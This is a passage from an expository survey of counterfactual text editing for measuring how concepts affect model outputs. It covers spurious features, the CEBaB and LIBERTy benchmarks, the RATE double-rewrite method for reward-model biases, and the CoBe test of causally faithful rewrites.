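Knowing the concepts doesn't settle what a particular writer would have written, either. Suppose that after a good meal half of all diners write "fine" and half write "superb", and after a bad one half write "bland" and half write "inedible". Perhaps emphatic people write "superb" after a good meal and "inedible" after a bad one. Or perhaps generous people write "superb" after a good meal and only "bland" after a bad one. Both explanations fit every collection of reviews, even one from an experiment that served good and bad food at random. But after a bad meal, the author of a "superb" review would have written "inedible" under the first explanation and "bland" under the second. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this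 ambiguity in general terms and recommends reporting bounds or uncertainty when the assumptions that would remove it cannot be checked.

### Which features should not matter?

Whether an off-target change spoils an edit depends on the outcome. When the outcome is the correct label for a text, such as "positive" or "negative", researchers disagree about which of the text's features should count.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They hold that in any problem that requires understanding language, every simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of the word "amazing". Film reviews with "amazing" tend to be positive, but the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader does not judge by it alone. Gardner and colleagues argue for this assumption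 and base their mathematics on it. Under this assumption, if a collector discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another review in its place, the share of positive reviews among those with the word is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, the share is two thirds, and collecting more reviews does not change it.

Gardner and colleagues also asked whether edits can remove such correlations. If the features and the edits to them are all independent, edited texts are free of these correlations only if the original texts had none, the edits change the label half the time, or the edits flip the feature every time. The last option would mean adding "amazing" to every review that lacked it. They call it "somewhat nonsensical for language data", and they doubt that human editors ever meet the independence assumptions. The result still fits two datasets they examined.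 Edits to a set of yes/no questions changed the answer somewhat less than half the time, and most of the correlations disappeared. Edits to film reviews changed the sentiment every time, as single-concept edits of sentiment usually do, and the correlations were about as strong as before.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a feature that carries no information about the label is different from one that has no effect on it. His toy sentences consist of a dish, a verb and an adjective, and only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. Let 40% of the sentences praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. Now suppose that these four sentences are equally common:

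| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |

Half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". No single word gives any information about the sentiment, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet changing either the verb or the adjective always flips the sentiment.

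The word pairs in these sentences still predict the label, since "was delicious" is always positive. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a model could memorise "very good" and "not bad" as positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean labelling "very good" negative half of the time, so a model could learn nothing from the pairs. In general, a dataset that balances every combination of features, up to the length of its longest text, contains no usable signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove the unwanted correlations and keep the useful ones. They doubt that this would be desirable, because readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy when they receive a gift.

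Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features by how changing them affects a text's label. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label produces the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation is often necessary but not sufficient. A reader needs to know whether a sentence contains "not" to tell whether it contradicts another, but "not" alone doesn't make a contradiction.

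The director's name is easy to test, because the tester can change it and see whether the prediction changes. Changing "not" should change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the word and change its surroundings, which brings in new features. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested whether a model called RoBERTa-large wrongly infers that one sentence follows from another because the two share most of their words. On pairs where that inference is wrong, the model was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set also required the model to understand passive sentences and words like "probably", so the low score may partly reflect difficulty with those.

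The pizza example supports Eisenstein's conclusion that nobody can define a spurious feature without knowledge of the task. The data cannot show that the dish is irrelevant to the sentiment, so somebody has to know that already.

### Clean enough for the outcome

The objections and the replies to them rest on different kinds of support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A total cannot change while its parts and weights stay the same | Proved, but only for concepts defined as totals |
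| A concept with many wordings has no well-defined effect | Argued and disputed |
| Changing only the target concept produces an absurd text | Depends on the concept and the text |
| Unlabelled data cannot separate independent factors | Proved for arbitrary data-generating processes |
| Unlabelled text can separate content from style | Proved under conditions that real text may not meet |
| Every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious | Assumed, with arguments |
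| A feature can be uninformative and still affect the label, or the reverse | Proved by example |
| Balancing every combination of features leaves nothing to learn | Proved |

None of this proves that clean edits are impossible. No general proof could exist, because Eisenstein's toy language allows clean edits. In that language, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" changes the dish but nothing that affects the sentiment.

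The best defense of editing extends this to real texts, since a clean edit may change anything that can't affect the outcome. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* similarly describes a variable as a suitable cause to study only if interventions on it are well defined with respect to the particular effect. Suppose an editor replaces "excellent" with "bland" in the review "The lobster was excellent. The waiter was rude," and a person then guesses the star rating. It is hard to think of anything the edit changes, besides the opinion of the food, that would influence the guess much. No other detail in the review conflicts with the lobster being bland, since the remark about the waiter fits either version.

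The reply seems weaker when the outcome is a language model's output, since 14.1% of medical answers changed after a harmless paraphrase. But an edit can be useful without being perfectly clean. *CEPAE* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals for time series, cites a proof that data with several hidden background variables do not determine exact counterfactuals in general. It also quotes the proof's source, which calls exactness "often too strong" a demand when users can tolerate small errors.

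Whether an edit's unintended changes are small enough to ignore depends on the size of the effect being measured. If rewording a review never moves its predicted rating by more than 0.1 stars, and making the food bad lowers it by a full star, then the wording can explain at most a tenth of the drop. In Yang and colleagues' medical questions, paraphrasing changed almost as many answers as swapping the gender did, so an edit that changes both gender and wording reveals little about the effect of gender.

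## What do benchmarks of counterfactual texts show?

Whether an edit is clean enough depends on how much else it changes, and judging that requires a second text for comparison. Several research groups have built collections that pair each original text with a version that should differ in one concept. People wrote the edits in the earliest collections, which were used to train and test classifiers.

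For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews did poorly on the other set. Training on the two sets combined, called *counterfactually augmented data*, largely solved the problem. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, published the same year, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts take test examples from ten datasets and make small edits that usually changed the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on these *contrast sets* than on the original tests.

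Edited texts help unevenly as training data. Joshi and He (2022) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that editors tend to change only some of the features that matter, and that a model trained on their edits may neglect the rest. For example, if every editor makes a restaurant review negative by swapping its adjectives, a model can learn to rely on adjectives and overlook other evidence, such as diners leaving before dessert. Joshi and He also found that such edits can strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

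In most of these collections, the editors changed the answer itself, such as the sentiment of a review. To measure a concept's effect, editors need to change something that influences the answer, such as what the review says about the food, and record whether the other concepts changed too.

### Restaurant reviews edited by crowdworkers

Abraham and colleagues built *CEBaB* for this purpose. They started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They asked each crowdworker to make a review positive or negative about the food, service, ambiance or noise, or to remove any opinion on that aspect, while keeping everything else the same. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. For each text, five workers then labelled the aspects as positive, negative or unknown, and five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars.

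In 99% of the edits, at least three of the five labellers gave the edited aspect the label the editor had been asked to produce. This figure covers only that aspect, so an edit meant to make the food bad would count as a success even if it also made the waiter rude.

A second step catches some of those cases. To measure effects, Abraham and colleagues use *edit pairs*, which are two texts that descend from the same original and whose labels differ on only one aspect. If an edit to the food aspect also changed the majority label for service, the edited text can't be paired with its original to measure the effect of food. This excludes spillover that shows up in the labels for the four aspects, but not changes in tone, length, level of detail or anything else that has no label.

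Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of pairs, some of which differ in more than the intended concept. One original reads "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." An editor asked to make the noise negative changed the ending to "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the word "HOTEL". The majority rating fell from three stars to one, and the benchmark treats the whole drop as an effect of noise. In a pair about service, one text praises a quiet ambiance and the other misspells "quiet" as "quite" twice. In a pair about food, one text has five exclamation marks in a row and the other has none.

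The size of the edits supports the same conclusion. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of characters changed by the length of the longer text, so 0 means the texts are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. Replacing "excellent" with "inedible" in the two-sentence lobster review would score about 0.06. The real edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, and an edit in the upper cluster replaces most of the review. Abraham and colleagues note that large edits show the workers took the task seriously, but such edits also leave more room for off-target changes.

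The labels also don't record how strong the sentiment is. One original in the sample calls the food "average", and three of five labellers marked it as negative. The editor changed this to "above average", which all five marked as positive. This pair and one that goes from "disgusting" to "superb" would both count as a change from negative to positive.

Some types of pair are much rarer than others:

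| Aspect | Negative and positive | Negative and unknown | Positive and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |

Estimating the effect of removing a complaint about noise uses less than a sixth as many pairs as the same estimate for complaints about food.

Two edits exist for 176 combinations of an original review and an editing goal, which makes it possible to check how much the result depends on the editor. Abraham and colleagues found that the majority ratings of the two edits mostly differed by no more than one star. They consider this a minor problem, since the average ratings differed only slightly. But one star is a lot for a single review, given that changing an aspect from negative to positive raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars for food, 0.98 for service,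 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Averaging over hundreds of pairs should mostly cancel out accidental differences between editors, but not habits they share, such as using stronger words than real diners do.

Abraham and colleagues looked for traces of individual editors by training a classifier to tell which of ten workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, against 10% for random guessing, so the workers left hardly any individual traces. Finding traces common to all the workers would require a different classifier, trained to tell edited reviews from original ones.

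The human ratings can also be compared with a model's predictions. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to predict the stars. The effects of food and noise on its predictions were 1.90 and 0.75 stars, close to their effects on people's ratings. The effect of service was 1.42 stars, almost half a star more than for people, and the effect of ambiance was 1.27, a third of a star more. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of numbers as well aligned. An auditor might care about the gaps for service and ambiance, but would have to rule out that BERT was reacting to something else the editors had changed.

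### A simple baseline beats most explanation methods

*CEBaB* is mainly meant to test *explanation methods*, which estimate how much a concept influences a model's output. Each method receives an original review and estimates how the model's output would change if, say, the food were bad. The benchmark compares that estimate with the change the human edit produced.

The human edit's effect and the method's estimate are both lists of numbers, one for each possible rating. Suppose there are three ratings, the human edit changes their probabilities by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and the method estimates +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Abraham and colleagues use three measures of error. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.14. The difference between their overall sizes is 0.10. The cosine distance, which compares only their directions, is 0.13. Later papers average the three, which gives 0.13 here.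 A perfect estimate would score zero.

One method, meant only as a baseline, finds a real review whose aspects match those the edited review should have and uses it as the counterfactual text. For the lobster review with the rude waiter, it would pick another diner's review with bad food, a pretty room and rude service. The two reviews may have nothing else in common. Yet when BERT predicted ratings out of five stars, this baseline had an average error of 0.62 across the three measures, the lowest of any method Abraham and colleagues tried. A simple statistical model of the ratings came close, at 0.64. The errors were 0.87 for pure guessing and 0.97 for ConceptSHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among concepts.

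The comparison was slightly uneven, because the baseline had information that several of the other methods lacked: the direction in which the concept would change. None of the methods was trained on edited reviews, either. Still, a method that is less accurate than guessing is hard to recommend, whatever information it lacked.

### Language models as editors

Gat and colleagues also tested having a language model, ChatGPT, rewrite the review. The average error across the five models being explained was 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. Matching with real reviews gave errors between 0.52 and 0.70, depending on how the method chose the match. Picking a random review with the right value of the target concept gave an error of 0.66.

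T5, a far smaller model than ChatGPT, performed best, with an error of 0.28. Gat and colleagues had trained it on pairs of original reviews and human edits from the same benchmark. This training may have taught T5 to write better counterfactual texts, or it may have taught T5 to write like the crowdworkers whose edits were the reference for measuring error.

Earlier results have the same ambiguity. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, had GPT-3 rewrite reviews using prompts that contained either human edits or pairs of real reviews that agreed on every labelled aspect except the target. When the model being explained was an LSTM, an older type of network, the average error was 0.41 with the human edits and 0.58 with the real pairs. Wu and colleagues also trained copies of a model to predict how the original would respond to a changed concept.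 For BERT, one version of this method had an error of 0.35 after training on human edits and 0.49 after training on real pairs.

Wu and colleagues conclude that explanations depend on the quality of the counterfactual texts used in training. That is plausible, because editing a review avoids many of the differences found between two reviews by different diners. But human edits also supplied the correct answers in the test, so the benchmark can't show whether training on human edits helps because they are good counterfactual texts or because they resemble the texts used in the test.

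Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about five topics, including abortion and feminism. The concepts were the writer's age, gender and job, and the models being explained predicted whether the writer supported or opposed the topic. This time GPT-4 wrote the reference texts. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matching method. Gat and colleagues point out that the references, like the rewrites, came from a language model. They also deliberately made matching harder by only allowing matches from tweets on a different topic.

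In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked to change the writer of a tweet from a teenage girl to a farmer. It placed her "out in the fields", but it also replaced "OMG" with "Gosh" and "stepmom" with "ma", which reflects a stereotype of how farmers talk. A rewrite by ChatGPT might well contain similar changes, and it would then agree with the reference because both follow the same stereotype, which has little to do with real farmers.

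### Texts with a known causal history

A human edit is a guess at what a diner would have written after a different meal. In *LIBERTy*, Toker and colleagues avoid this guess by generating the texts from a causal model that they specify in full. They change the variable for one concept, keep the background variables at the same values, and generate the text again. The new text is called a *structural counterfactual*.

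In their CV data, for instance, this equation determines a candidate's education:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

The computer rounds the result to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, age has three groups numbered from 0 to 2, and race is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian. The noise is a random number that stands for everything else about the person. A Hispanic woman in the middle age group with noise of 0.4 gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To find out what her CV would have said if she had been a man, Toker and colleagues follow three steps that Pearl laid out:

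1. Keep the background variables from the original. This step is called abduction, and here it means keeping the noise at 0.4.
2. Change the target concept, so gender becomes 1.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Education is now 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience and certificates depend on education, so the computer updates them as well.

With noise of 0.1, the woman would have had a bachelor's degree whatever her gender. The same change of gender can therefore affect two people differently even when their recorded characteristics are identical.

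GPT-4o turns the final list of concepts into text, with the randomness in its word choice switched off. The same concepts would then always produce the same words, so Toker and colleagues also give the model a *persona* (a few invented facts about the writer) and a *template* (an outline). The original and its counterfactual share both.

The benchmark has three datasets, and its texts average more than 300 words. In the first dataset, a nurse answers questions from a personnel officer, and the model being explained predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Toker and colleagues adapted this dataset's causal graph from a study of nurses in Minnesota. The second consists of posts by patients describing their symptoms, and the model has to distinguish between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Its templates come from real Reddit posts. The third consists of personal statements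 by job applicants, which the model sorts into three levels of quality. Together, the datasets contain 3,247 pairs of an original text and a counterfactual.

Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and, according to Toker and colleagues, found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the CV data. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily. The annotators also rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts of a pair in two parallel worlds, with an average score of 4.44 out of 5. Toker and colleagues say the annotators saw the counterfactuals as realistic variants that differ in only one concept. However, a high plausibility score does not establish that only one concept changed, and many of the pairs differ in several concepts by design.

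The printed examples contain many off-target changes. In one pair of CVs, the applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium and every other listed concept stays the same. But the new statement says that she has led teams and increased client engagement, neither of which the original mentions. A model that screens CVs could easily respond to these additions. In a pair of medical posts, the edit was meant to remove the patient's slight weakness. GPT-4o dropped the sentence about fatigue but added that the patient finds it hard to keep up with the energy of a niece and nephew. In a third pair, a male nurse called James trained for a higher licence before choosing a lower one, whereas his female counterpart has no name and held the lower licence from the start.

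A structural counterfactual may therefore differ from the original text in more than the concept being changed. It is exact in the sense that the invented process would have produced that text, but the process includes how GPT-4o responds to a slightly different prompt. Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" rather than gold because the process and the texts are artificial.

### The ranking turns over

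Toker and colleagues measure the same average error as before and add *order-faithfulness*, which measures whether a method ranks the effects of two changes correctly. For example, if losing a master's degree lowers a candidate's chance of the top label more than losing a certificate does, the method should estimate a larger drop for the degree. The score is the share of these comparisons that the method gets right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if ties were rare.

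The table shows their averages across five explained models and three datasets, next to the errors that Gat and colleagues found on the human-edited reviews:

| Source of the counterfactual text | Error, human-edited reviews | Error, generated texts | Order-faithfulness, generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a language model | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
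| Match on general similarity of the texts | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by a model trained on the same prediction task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The last method represents each text by the internal state of a small model trained to predict the label, and picks the texts with the most similar states. The errors in the two columns are not strictly comparable, because the models being explained differ and Toker and colleagues averaged over the three closest matches, so what matters is the order of the methods within each column. Rewrites ranked first on the human-edited reviews and last on the generated texts.

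Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts. On the reviews, both people and language models make small changes to an existing text, so a test against human edits mainly measures how well a model imitates human editors. On the generated texts, a method has to predict what the underlying process would have produced. They argue for this explanation without testing it experimentally, but the results from T5 and GPT-3 fit it.

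The same reasoning applies to Toker and colleagues' own benchmark. GPT-4o wrote both the references and the texts available for matching, using the same process, while a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the rewrites. Toker and colleagues mention the shared origin as a reason why matching did well. In each of the three benchmarks, the winning method drew its texts from a source similar to that of the references: edits by people or models for the reviews, edits by models for the tweets, and output from the same generator for the interviews, posts and CVs. None of the rankings measures how close each method comes to what real diners or applicants would have written.

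The benchmarks also measure different effects. Two edited reviews form a pair only if they match on the other three aspects, whereas the generated counterfactuals include the consequences of the change and so measure its total effect.

The medical data suggest that this is not the main reason for the reversal. If it were, rewrites should do worst where concepts have many consequences. Five of the seven symptoms in the medical data affect no other concept, and the other two affect only headache, so an editor can usually change only the target. Yet rewrites had their highest error on these data, 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the nurse interviews and 0.52 for the CVs. The best matching method had an error of 0.36 on the medical data and nearly the same on the other two datasets, so the medical data were not unusually hard for every method.

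Some of the medical scores look odd. For Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, the rewrites had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, far worse than guessing. This could happen if many of the rewrites left the prediction exactly as it was. The estimated effects would then be tied at zero, and a tie can't match a reference in which one effect is larger. That would mean Gemini's edits were too weak to change Llama's predictions, which is a different problem from editing without information about the causal graph. The published averages are not enough to confirm this explanation.

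An exception in the other direction occurred when the explained model was GPT-4o and the texts were CVs. Rewrites then had the lowest error of all the methods, 0.43 against 0.50 for the best match, although their order-faithfulness was still the lowest. Toker and colleagues report the overall pattern correctly, but matching would not necessarily be better for explaining how GPT-4o screens CVs.

The imitation argument also doesn't explain the last row of the table. Matching by a trained model was no better than picking a random match on the reviews, but it was the best method on the generated texts. Human editing habits can't explain why the matching methods changed rank relative to each other. Part of the reason may be that Toker and colleagues built this matcher from DeBERTa, which is also one of the five models they explained. The matcher's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o.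 It seems to work best when the matcher and the explained model have learned the same task from the same kind of data.

### Does it matter that the texts are artificial?

Critics could say that a benchmark with invented equations and machine-written texts reveals little about real texts. Some of the equations are arbitrary. The education equation, for example, doesn't match any real process. It treats race as a number, so changing a candidate from Black to Asian adds 1.2 points, three times as much as changing the candidate from Black to Hispanic.

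Toker and colleagues reply that the benchmark doesn't need to resemble the world, because it is meant to check whether an explanation method recovers how a particular model responds to particular texts. Those responses are real even if the candidates are invented. This argument is convincing for the models they trained on the generated data. If a method can't recover the effects in a small, fully known world, there is no obvious reason to expect it to work in a larger one.

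The reply is weaker as a defence of the verdict on rewrites. To predict the reference text, Gemini had to guess how a change of race would alter a candidate's education in an invented world whose rules it had never seen. An editor with perfect knowledge of the real labour market could fail this test. The matching methods had 500 texts from the invented world to work with. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that language models lack this exposure and treat it as a reason to prefer smaller methods that learn from the data. But the rewrites may have done worse because Gemini lacked information, not because language models edit badly. Showing Gemini some of the 500 texts before it edits would help to test which explanation is right.

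The clear advantage of the artificial texts is that the reference is correct by construction. When people edit a real review, nobody knows what the diner would have written, so an error in the reference looks the same as an error in the method. Whether the generated reference is the right thing to predict is still open to dispute, so the benchmark is a better test of total effects in a known process than of whether an edit changes only the intended concept.

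### How sensitive is GPT-4o to race, gender and age?

The generated pairs can also serve to examine a model directly. Toker and colleagues report that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of their training, although GPT-4o was the only such model they tested. The nurse interviews gave these values for the total change in the label probabilities, next to the true effect of each concept in the invented world:

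| Concept | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Race | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Age | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Department | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| Seniority | 0.413 | 0.560 |
| Licence | 0.279 | 0.572 |
| Years as a nurse | 0.256 | 0.613 |

Race is an exception to the claim. GPT-4o's value for race is above the true effect and is the highest of the five models Toker and colleagues tested, three of which they had trained on these interviews. In the CV data, GPT-4o's values for race, gender and age are all below the true effects.

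Most of the effects of race and gender could come from the department in which a nurse works, so the result for race doesn't have to mean that GPT-4o judges nurses by their race. In the causal graph, race and gender both affect the department, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. Age doesn't affect the department, and it has the lowest value of the three. The sizes of the effects also roughly fit this explanation, although the averages can't prove it. A change of race shifts the number behind the department by 0.67 on average, if all such changes are equally common, and a change of gender shifts it by 0.5. The ratio between these shifts is about 1.3, and the ratio between GPT-4o's values for race and gender is about 1.2.

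The low values also occur for non-demographic concepts. GPT-4o responds less to a nurse's licence and years of experience than to gender or age. In the CV data, its values for race (0.417) and age (0.355) are higher than for volunteering (0.251) and certificates (0.227). Llama 3.1 has values between 0.20 and 0.23 for every concept in the nurse interviews, so it seems to respond weakly to all of them. There is also no reason to expect a model that was never exposed to the invented world to reproduce its true effects.

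Training against bias may still have contributed, but these numbers can't show whether it did. To learn whether GPT-4o responds to race itself, an auditor would need pairs of interviews in which the race changes while the department, the licence and the seniority stay the same.

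## Do language models change only what they are asked to change?

Rewrites by language models beat matching with real reviews on *CEBaB* and did worse than matching on *LIBERTy*, but neither result shows what else the rewriter changed. If someone asks a model to make a typo-filled film review more positive and change nothing else, the model usually corrects the spelling too. This happens because the model writes the whole text again, and it tends to write clean, well-formatted text.

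### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, devised a way to measure a concept's effect despite such habits. They studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models. Developers use these scores in training as a stand-in for human preferences, so they want to know whether a reward model favours, say, long answers or cheerful ones.

Their clearest example uses a concept that should not matter at all, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to a review that does, and GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant. GPT-4o then rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again. A reward model scored all three texts:

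| Version | How it begins | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The usual method, the *single-rewrite estimator*, compares the original with the first rewrite:

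−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Starting with a vowel seems to cost two points. But the first rewrite also removed the typos, which the reward model dislikes. RATE ignores the original's score and compares the second rewrite with the first:

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Both of these texts have been through the rewriter and neither has typos, so only the first word is left to explain a difference.

In general, let R be the score and let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of text y that sets the concept to w. For a text that has the concept, the estimated effect is

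R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a text that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over texts that have the concept estimates the IATT, and the average over all texts estimates the IATE.

The method can also handle changes that nobody would have predicted. One review begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and when it reversed the edit, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Because both rewrites say "ex-girlfriend", this unintended change doesn't affect the comparison between them.

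### When do the changes cancel?

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the estimates are right on average and get closer to the truth as the number of texts grows. They divide a text into the target concept W, the properties Z that the rewriter never changes, and the properties ξ that it may change by accident, such as spelling.

The first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The second is that these properties add to the score separately from everything else:

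R = (a part that depends on W and Z) + (a part that depends on ξ)

The proof is short. The second rewrite's score contains the first part with W = 1, and the first rewrite's score contains it with W = 0. Both scores also contain the part for ξ. The rewriter draws ξ from the same distribution both times, so this part has the same average in both and cancels when we subtract the average scores. The changes only need to match on average, not within each pair of texts.

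The first assumption fails in the lobster review if the rewriter also changes when the diners leave. Suppose it has them leave early whenever it makes the lobster bad and stay until closing whenever it makes the lobster good, and the reward model's score doesn't depend on the food but rises by a point if the diners stay. The original scores 4, the first rewrite 3 and the second rewrite 4. RATE and the single rewrite both give an effect of one point, although the isolated effect of the food is zero. Rewriting twice doesn't help because the second rewrite undoes the off-target change along with the target one.

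The second assumption fails if the concept affects the reward model's score differently in tidy and untidy texts. Suppose the model gives 2 points to every review with typos, whatever the sentiment, but gives a correctly spelled review 4 points if it is positive and 3 if it is negative. In a collection where every review has typos, the true effect of sentiment is zero. But the rewriter fixes the typos on the first pass, so RATE compares 4 with 3 and estimates an effect of 1 point. That is the effect of sentiment on correctly spelled reviews, which may be useful to know but is not the effect in this collection.

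In its mathematical form, the first assumption also requires the accidental properties to come from the same distribution after every rewrite, whatever the text looked like before. Fixing typos meets this condition, because a text without typos can't lose any more, but changes that accumulate don't. If each rewrite makes the text a little more polite, and that adds half a point, the second rewrite scores half a point more than the first because of politeness alone. RATE is then half a point too high for texts that had the concept and half a point too low for texts that lacked it. These errors cancel in an evenly split collection, but a researcher who rewrites only texts with the concept would report half a point of effect that doesn't exist.

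Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient, not necessary, and say the theorem only shows that rewriting twice can work. In some of their printed samples, it is hard to say what the method measured. In one, an assistant says it doesn't understand the question and asks what "task rabbit" means. When GPT-4o had to make this reply positive, it explained the service Task Rabbit instead, and the second rewrite kept the explanation. The comparison therefore measures sentiment in an explanation that the assistant never gave.

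In another sample, a reply is labeled negative although it calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The first rewrite calls the soup "wonderful" and the second calls it "disappointing". The original scores 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.002, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.052. The larger figure may well be a better estimate of how much hostile wording lowers the score, but it has little to do with the original reply, which was never hostile. Reber and colleagues warn about such cases, where the concept is poorly defined for the text, and say they checked for them when choosing datasets.

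### Do reward models prefer long answers?

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer, by adding typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive comparison (the raw difference between these reviews and the rest, before any rewriting) fell further below zero. The single-rewrite estimate also fell, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

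Their second test asked whether length affects a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to sentiment. They drew several samples of about 9,000 film reviews, ranging from one in which positive and negative reviews were equally long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive comparison gave very different results across the samples. Both rewriting methods gave estimates close to zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. A single rewrite therefore did fairly well in this test. The double rewrite's advantage was largest in the typo experiment, which they designed around a known habit of GPT-4o. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness when it was correlated with complexity. The true effect was unknown but should not have changed between samples, and the double-rewrite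 estimate was again the steadiest.

With real reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One model they tested, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. By their estimates, it improved less than it appeared to in the naive comparison, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

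An answer about video games shows how the effect of other changes can be mistaken for the effect of length. The original is short and informal, beginning "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". GPT-4o made it longer and more polished, which raised the score from 0.117 to 0.155. The second rewrite shortened the answer but kept the polish, and scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original, but 0.007 when it is compared with the second rewrite.

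The naive figure is still a valid measure of the natural effect of length in that collection. RATE estimates that lengthening a given answer raises its reward by less, but this estimate depends on how GPT-4o lengthens answers. The instruction to "change *nothing* else" is impossible to follow, because making an answer longer requires adding something to it. If GPT-4o adds padding where a human expert would add information, RATE's smaller estimate reflects the effect of padding.

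Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use imperfect rewrites for training instead of measurement. They consider ideal counterfactual texts intractable to produce, and accept that an edit meant to make an answer clearer may also make it longer. They train the reward model to prefer the clearer version. Then they pair the same two answers with an unrelated question that neither answers, and train the model to score them equally. This is meant to stop the model from rewarding length for its own sake. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. This is good evidence that imperfect edits can improve a model, but it doesn't make those edits more reliable for measurement.

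### Edits that change the causes

Fixing typos is a stylistic habit. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a different fault, changing the facts of the story. It contains 2,377 short scenarios, averaging 38 words, each with a request to rewrite the text to show what would have happened if one event had been different.

In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. Last night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. Raghavan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a version in which he had listened to classical music. In the model's version, he listened to a symphony and the sky was perfectly clear. Music doesn't move clouds, so the sky should have stayed overcast.

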